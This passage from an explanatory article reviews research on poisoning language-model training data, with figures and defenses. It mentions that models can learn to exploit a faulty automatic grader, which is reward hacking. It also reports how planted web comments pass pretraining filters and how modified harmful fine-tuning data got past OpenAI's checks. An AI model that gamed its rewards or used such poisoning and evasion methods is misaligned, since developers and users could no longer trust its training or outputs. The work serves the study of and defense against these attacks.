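| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 planted pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate does not account for spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and other pipelines may filter differently.

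The comparison with 250 documents may also exaggerate the risk. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents planted by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 3 percent as much text as 250 of those documents, and neither study shows that this would be enough to poison a model.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor. They measured how often each model found a statement more likely when it favored the promoted company than when the names were swapped. Each model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, so their results allow a rough comparison of count and share:

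| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards the promoted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, even when its share of the training data differed tenfold. Model size also differs between the rows, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the results of Souly and colleagues and involves no special trigger.

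Planted text has already reached public datasets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a pretraining dataset. These counts are lower bounds because they cover only three known addresses. The study didn't measure whether any of this text changed a model.

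### Which defenses worked

The defenses tested on language models didn't need a corruption rate, but they worked unevenly.

Web filters mostly select documents by their form. Zhang and colleagues checked code from one of the tools by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of the samples. A public filtering pipeline nevertheless kept 93.6 percent of the tool's code, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. Some developers have a model rewrite the training text to improve its quality. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

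Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining reduced the backdoors' success rate slowly and only partly. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly before this clean training faded at different speeds, depending on how the planted examples had been spread over the earlier training. In fine-tuning, when all the planted examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

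Training against the unwanted behavior worked faster. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. The same approach reduced the success rate almost to zero in the pretrained model. A developer can't choose such examples without knowing what the backdoor does.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave conflicting results. Graf and colleagues found that it reduced the largest model's shift from 19.0 to 2.6 points at a planted share of 0.1 percent, and that larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7 percent after the last. One possible reason is that ordinary examples can shift a general preference between companies but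 rarely include the situation that triggers a backdoor.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. At the largest size, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. OpenAI's checks caught some of the models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data, including a version of GPT-4o. But after the researchers modified the harmful examples, a version that refused only 4 percent of harmful test requests passed the checks.

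These studies didn't test the spectral filter or similar methods that remove a set share of the data. Knowing ε would not make the planted documents easy to find. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus was planted, too few for a random audit of practical size to find.

### Errors that nobody planted

When random mistakes occur on ordinary inputs, the share of bad records matters, not just their number. If annotators flip 10 percent of labels, a flexible classifier learns the same distorted probabilities from a million records as from 10,000.

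In Khan and Abusager's tests on handwritten digits and photographs of clothing, the share of corrupted training images made little difference to the effect of planted marks. The simple classifiers gave the attacker's label to at least 96.7 percent of marked images in both datasets, while their accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Accidental errors can be just as concentrated. Bowen and colleagues designed their slanted-news data to imitate careless selection by a well-meaning company. The slanted examples all concerned one politician, and the rest of the data was passages from books. Almost all the fine-tuning data about that politician was therefore slanted, although slanted examples made up at most 2 percent of the total. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score.

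Developers often collect preference data by asking people which of two answers is better, then fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the two answers' scores.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.9. Both score differences are then 2.20, and people prefer A to C with probability 0.988. If 10 percent of the recorded choices are flipped at random, the three probabilities become 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89. The first two imply differences of 1.52 each, or 3.03 in total, but the third implies a total of 2.09, so no set of scores fits all three. With equal numbers of each comparison, maximum likelihood gives a difference of 1.28 between neighboring answers.

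The ranking is still correct, but the reward model understates the differences by 42 percent. Systematic errors could change the ranking, for example if annotators choose the longer answer when they are in a hurry. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on backdoors in fine-tuning, including in preference data, didn't vary the amounts of clean and planted data separately. That work therefore doesn't show whether the number of planted examples or their share of the data matters more for preferences.

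### Faulty rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of each action in each situation. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies Huber's model to the rewards. The clean rewards need only have finite variance.

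Maity and Mitra's method stores all past rewards for each entry in the table and uses their trimmed mean in place of the latest reward. If the trimmed mean is implausibly large, the method uses zero instead. It requires ε or an upper bound on ε, and a looser bound gives a weaker guarantee. They list a version that works without this knowledge as future work.

With enough data, the largest error in the table is at most of order

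σ√ε / (λ(1−γ))

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean rewards, and λ is the frequency of the least-visited entry. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can beat an error of order σ√ε/(1−γ). The same √ε appears in the error for estimating a mean when only the variance is bounded. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because errors in the rewards add up over future steps. If σ is 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the error floor is about 1, ignoring constants. If the least-visited entry comes up in 1 percent of steps, the method's bound is 100 times this floor.

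A follow-up paper, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), closes this gap. Its method collects a large batch of data, computes robust averages and then updates the whole table at once, instead of updating it after every step. The corruption term in its bound no longer depends on λ, so the bound matches the floor. The method also handles wrong reports of which situation followed an action. If these occur at rate ε_s, they add an error of order ε_s/(1−γ)², with a constant that depends on the size of the rewards.

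Maity and Mitra tested the new method in a simulated grid world with 100 situations and 40 actions, and gave it the true corruption rates. Genuine rewards averaged at most 10, while corrupted ones were −1,000,000. Even a corruption rate of 0.1 percent lowers the average reward by about 1,000. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust method came close to the correct values. Rewards this extreme are easy to trim, so the simulation doesn't test the subtler corruption that produces the error floor.

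If genuine rewards have no random variation, the floor disappears. Every genuine reward for the same action in the same situation is then identical, so the median recovers it exactly as long as most stored rewards are genuine. This might suit language models that learn from automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests.

However, the theory assumes that every reward has the same chance of being corrupted. A faulty grader may instead accept the same wrong answer every time. The corruption rate for that answer is then 1, and neither a median nor a trimmed mean can correct it. Training also makes rewarded answers more frequent, so the overall corruption rate can rise as the model learns to exploit the fault. Finally, both methods need many rewards for every entry in a finite table, but a language model rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice. Maity and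 Mitra leave the extension to function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work.
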